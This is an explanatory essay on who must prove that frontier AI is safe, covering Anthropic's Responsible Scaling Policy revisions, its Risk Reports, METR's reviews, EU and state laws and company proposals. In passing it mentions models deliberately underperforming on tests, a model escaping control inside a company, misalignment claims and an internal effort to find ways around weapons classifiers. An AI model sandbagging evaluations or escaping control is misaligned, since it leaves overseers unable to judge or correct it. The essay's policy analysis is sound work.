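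Some of his readers questioned the politics. Geoffrey Miller replied that surveys showed considerable public support for a global pause. Ryan Greenblatt thought people might support a pause on building larger models but doubted they would accept one that also covered hardware. He argued that stopping for more than ten years would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia and eliminate a great many jobs.

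Others objected that an RSP lets a company continue until somebody finds clear evidence of danger. One defender answered that a good RSP requires a strong safety argument before every risky step, and that making companies test for danger already puts the burden on them. Anthropic argued at the time that its models had shown too little dangerous ability in tests to need stronger safeguards. The defender thought this kept the overall risk below 1%, but acknowledged that the argument would eventually fail, for instance because a model might learn to do badly on tests on purpose, or because its abilities might jump between rounds of tests.

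This defender saw the real dispute as being about how good the tests were, but it was also about the standard of proof. A risk just under 1% is almost a thousand times the limit that *Affirmative safety* suggests for loss of control, so people who agree that developers must prove safety can still disagree widely about whether they have done so. And if a company goes ahead when its tests are inconclusive, the burden is really on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, however much testing the company has done.

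In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, argued for using tests of ability first. Hubinger thought developers could already test reliably for dangerous abilities but not yet for safety. A model that cannot do much harm is safe whatever its goals, so early on the safety case can rest on inability. Once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, the developer needs a different kind of argument, which it may not have ready.

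### Objections to the rule

Many people suspect that a duty to prove safety is really a ban. One of Wasil's readers said that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, and that anyone who wanted to ban AI development should say so. The reader expected a looser rule to produce either a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could afford to write, or proof of something narrow and mostly irrelevant, such as that a model would never print a slur.

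The suspicion is justified for the strictest standards. Greg Colbourn, commenting on a copy of Wasil's post, demanded that any model that could grow into a superintelligence be perfectly aligned, with no ways to fail, which no engineer could show about anything. Zvi Mowshowitz signed the statement he discusses in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, but he wants the risk to be far lower than it is now, not zero.

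Another reader suggested asking for "evidence" instead of "proof". In practice, that might mean a company reports how much effort it put into looking for problems and that it found none. This concedes too much, because it brings back the norm that Wasil was attacking. A safety case with a numerical limit is better. It falls short of certainty, but the developer still has to explain why finding no problems means that the model is safe. The rule might still amount to a temporary ban on a sufficiently capable model, and supporters should admit this. The rule is meant to stop such a model if nobody can make a good argument that it is safe.

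One problem with the comparison to medicines is that drug regulators tend to err on the side of delay. They get the blame when an approved drug kills people, but patients who die waiting for a good one are harder to see. One of Wasil's readers therefore preferred aviation as a model, since its regulators are strict and widely respected. Another replied that excessive caution about aircraft mostly costs money, whereas delaying a useful AI system, like delaying a vaccine, might lead to deaths. I find the reply persuasive about the harm from delay, but a regulator can allow for that harm when it sets the limit on risk. A larger benefit raises that limit, B/H, and the regulator can still require the developer to show that the risk is below it.

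If only conscientious companies, or only those in strict countries, have to prove safety, less cautious developers may also build the most powerful systems first. Karnofsky similarly worried that badly designed regulation could drive out the people most concerned about risk while others raced ahead. A law that binds every company in a country solves this problem only within that country.

The argument is also dangerously easy to make. Suppose two companies each believe that their own system carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and their rival's a 3% risk. Each concludes that it should release first to keep the other from doing so, though both would prefer that neither did. The critic of early RSPs attacked an exception for companies that consider their rivals more dangerous, arguing that every company believes it is one of the good ones. If an exception is necessary, someone other than the company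 should decide when it applies.

A broader objection is that the same rule would have stifled most earlier technologies. Safety regulation has usually followed harm. American drug makers had no general duty to show that new medicines were safe until 1938, after a toxic one had killed more than a hundred people. One answer is to divide the burden, so that critics must first show that a type of technology could be seriously dangerous, and only then must manufacturers show that their own products are safe. This division would have spared most inventions, but it would have required the builders of nuclear weapons to guard against accidents before the first explosion, because it was already clear from theory what such weapons could do.

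Supporters of this division think critics have already met their part of the burden for AI. Someone who agrees may still think this justifies checks on particular models but not a general pause, which seems to require proof that AI as such can be safe. A pause is closer to checks on particular models if it lets developers proceed once they have shown that their own systems are safe. The Statement on Superintelligence makes no such exception for individual developers.

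### Acting on thin evidence

Some people doubt that critics have met their share of the burden of proof. Zed Tarar, commenting on Karnofsky's post, compared the critics to somebody who announces that an asteroid will wipe out humanity within 12 months and wants 2% of the world's GDP spent on preparing for it. Anyone would ask for the telescope data, but Tarar thought that fears about AI rested on a series of assumptions. Several members of Congress from California and the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a milder version of this argument against a state AI bill when they said that policy should rest on empirical evidence.

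The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful measures, but those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. The asteroid comparison hides this difficulty, because astronomers can track an asteroid without anyone's cooperation, whereas the companies that build AI hold much of the evidence about it. If governments wait for evidence before requiring these companies to disclose any, that evidence may never appear.

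Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against precautionary restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, so they would rather make society more resilient. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models safe. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, and email filters are better placed to stop the fraud.

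That is a difficulty for a rule requiring developers to prove safety, because they cannot prove much about what strangers will do with their models. The objection applies less to risks that arise before release, such as theft or a model escaping control inside the company. The case for resilience also depends on having time to build defenses, and people who expect transformative AI soon dispute that there will be time.

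Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless want governments to collect better evidence about AI's risks and failures, and so do many supporters of stricter rules. Lawyers distinguish between having to produce evidence and having to persuade a judge, and a government can similarly require developers to test their models and publish the results without requiring them to convince anybody that the models are safe. This makes it easier to learn whether stricter rules are necessary, but a company could publish alarming results, release the model anyway, and still comply.

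## Who carries the burden under company policies and laws

Most rules for advanced AI now require developers to produce evidence about their models, but few require them to convince anyone who could stop a release. Where the burden of proof falls depends on who must show what, to whom, and to what standard, and on what happens if they can't.

| Arrangement | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | If they cannot |
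|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Anthropic: its safeguards are adequate for its models | Its own leadership | Risks "below acceptable levels" | It pauses |
| Anthropic's policy since then | Anthropic: how large the risks are and why the benefits justify them | Its own leadership, sometimes with outside review | No fixed limit | No automatic consequence |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer: its model's systemic risks are acceptable | Itself, under EU supervision | Criteria the developer sets | It may not proceed |
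| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The state: the developer broke the law, for instance by not following its own published framework | A court | The usual civil standard | No penalty |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The government: a release poses an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage | A judge | Text unpublished as of October 2026 | The release goes ahead |

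Anthropic has tried policies with and without a duty to prove safety, and its experience is the best evidence so far of how such a duty works inside a company.

### When nobody could tell

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One purpose of the third level, ASL-3, was to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

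From October 2024 the policy also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the capability thresholds. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low, because its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter security against theft of the model, and programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

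Passing those tests was not strong evidence of danger either. A model can know a lot of biology without being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, but nine months after the decision Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

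When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on the policy's default. Anthropic's default was caution, so it added the safeguards and kept them, although nobody had shown that they were necessary. If its policy had required evidence of danger first, Anthropic would not have added them on the basis of the same tests and trial.

Caution was fairly easy in this case, because Anthropic could still release its models as long as it guarded them, and it judged the tradeoff reasonable. At higher levels the same default would have been far more disruptive. Karnofsky said that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely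 that the effect would be similar. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that its strictest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

### What Anthropic changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the implied commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic still thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not cause a catastrophe, but it now presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. It says third parties would ideally decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

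Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of its own safety goals. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

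A Risk Report only has to describe a system's risk accurately and explain whether the benefits justify it. Unlike a safety case, it does not have to show that the system is acceptably safe. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then decide what to do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems would pose much of the risk anyway.

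Karnofsky is partly defending his own work when he defends the change, since he helped to design RSPs and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. He now thinks the original idea was based on overestimates of how much tests would reveal about risk and of policymakers' appetite for an "assume AI is dangerous until proven safe" attitude. He had imagined a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. There is no such line in the zone of ambiguity. He expected that if Anthropic paused in that zone, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

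He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's risk assessments, because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have had dire consequences for the company. The assessments are uncertain enough that such pressure could affect them. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. This pressure is a serious problem for any company that judges its own safety case, and it is at least as good an argument for an outside judge as for a lighter burden of proof.

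### A broken promise?

Some of Karnofsky's readers accused Anthropic of breaking its word. One said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, without saying that this depended on other companies adopting similar policies. Another said that people had relied on the policy when choosing jobs. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically.

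He also pointed out that METR's original proposal let developers include an exception in case less careful rivals rushed ahead. But a company that used it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic changed the policy before any such emergency arose, and Karnofsky did not think the risk from its current systems was high. The critics are right about the wording. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but most people would understand a public commitment not to train or deploy a model as a promise.

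Other readers were more worried that releasing models without proof of low risk would become standard practice if no company had to provide it. Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and saw little harm in admitting it. He has also observed that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. This supports the critics' argument, because a company that stops trying to prove safety makes it harder for a law to require proof from everyone.

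Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little evidence about competitors to tell whether either promise applies. The policy lets the company continue when that evidence is inconclusive.

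By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. In this version, the company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but this wording does not oblige it to pause.

### The new policy in use

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks much like a safety case. It consists largely of numbered claims with supporting arguments. One claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) is low. Some are modest, such as the claim that certain kinds of catastrophic harm are "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The policy does not require Anthropic to stop if a claim turns out to be weak.

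In the report, Anthropic also disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its own verdict from February (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). This embarrassing admission gives some support to Karnofsky's view that companies will be more candid if candor does not force them to halt. It also shows that a company can decide to be cautious and then fail to apply its own safeguards everywhere.

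Outside reviewers have had more trouble judging how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR saw a great deal of private data, but it disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

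Anthropic has changed the threshold. It now covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. This reasoning may be sound, but because Anthropic defines the threshold, it also controls when the stricter rules begin.

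On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it based the decision on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Anthropic did not wait for conclusive evidence before saying it had met the threshold, but the consequences of meeting it are milder than they would once have been. Under version 3.4, a heavily redacted Risk Report on a model past the threshold must undergo a full outside review, but Anthropic does not have to stop developing or using the model.

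Later that month Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. So a company can hold back without a rule that forces it to, but nobody outside Anthropic could have required this delay or can require another.

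### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to prove safety. A developer that signs it promises to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". One of Karnofsky's critics cited this clause against his statement that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause under certain conditions. The clause does require a developer to stop if the risks are not found acceptable, but the developer makes that determination itself, using criteria from its own safety framework, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof and is also the first judge of whether it has met it.

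California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If a state sues a developer for failing to do so, the state must prove the violation. The laws make voluntary promises enforceable, but the developer still chooses most of what it promises. This creates an unfortunate incentive to write a vague framework, because a strict one creates more ways to break the law. Anthropic covers these legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so rewriting its RSP did not necessarily change its obligations under these laws.

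The federal government has combined voluntary arrangements with sudden intervention. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. If so, developers may have to satisfy the government without knowing its criteria. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

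In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to both internal and external audits, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

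### What the companies propose

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation, and OpenAI proposed one whose evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic later drafted a federal bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). California's SB 53 uses much the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

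Unlike most existing arrangements, the bill would let someone outside the company stop a release. But it appears to put the burden of proof on the government. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was when Anthropic could not establish after nine months of work that the biological risk was high, the Commerce Department would probably fail to meet that burden.

The bill's effect also depends on what counts as a risk of 50 deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills five million people has an expected toll of 50. A judge could block a model that poses this risk if the bill counts expected deaths, but the model could go on sale if the bill requires that 50 deaths be likely. Neely points out that the definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" will matter more than the headline figures, and that companies tend to propose standards they can meet.

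Amodei went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on those who argue that AI is too dangerous to build, at least for AI development as a whole.

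The speed limit is unusual because it does not require anyone to prove anything. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait applies whether the evidence is good, bad or unclear, so a company gains nothing by arguing that its model falls below a danger threshold. It must still admit that the model advances the frontier. The wait also gives testers time to find problems, but if they find nothing conclusive, the question of who must prove safety is still unresolved when it ends.

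Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability, under which AI companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but both think liability alone is not enough. The injured person normally has to prove the company's fault, and can do so only after the harm has happened. Liability is therefore little use against a catastrophe that leaves the company unable to pay or leaves no one able to sue it. Mowshowitz considers even the best practices that Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate".

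OpenAI's latest proposal puts more of the burden on developers. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its leaders, suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This resembles the original RSPs, except that the companies would act together, which addresses Karnofsky's main objection to one company pausing alone.

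It would need a reliable way to tell when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity. A developer could then build a much more dangerous model that stayed below the limit, without ever having to show that its safeguards were adequate.
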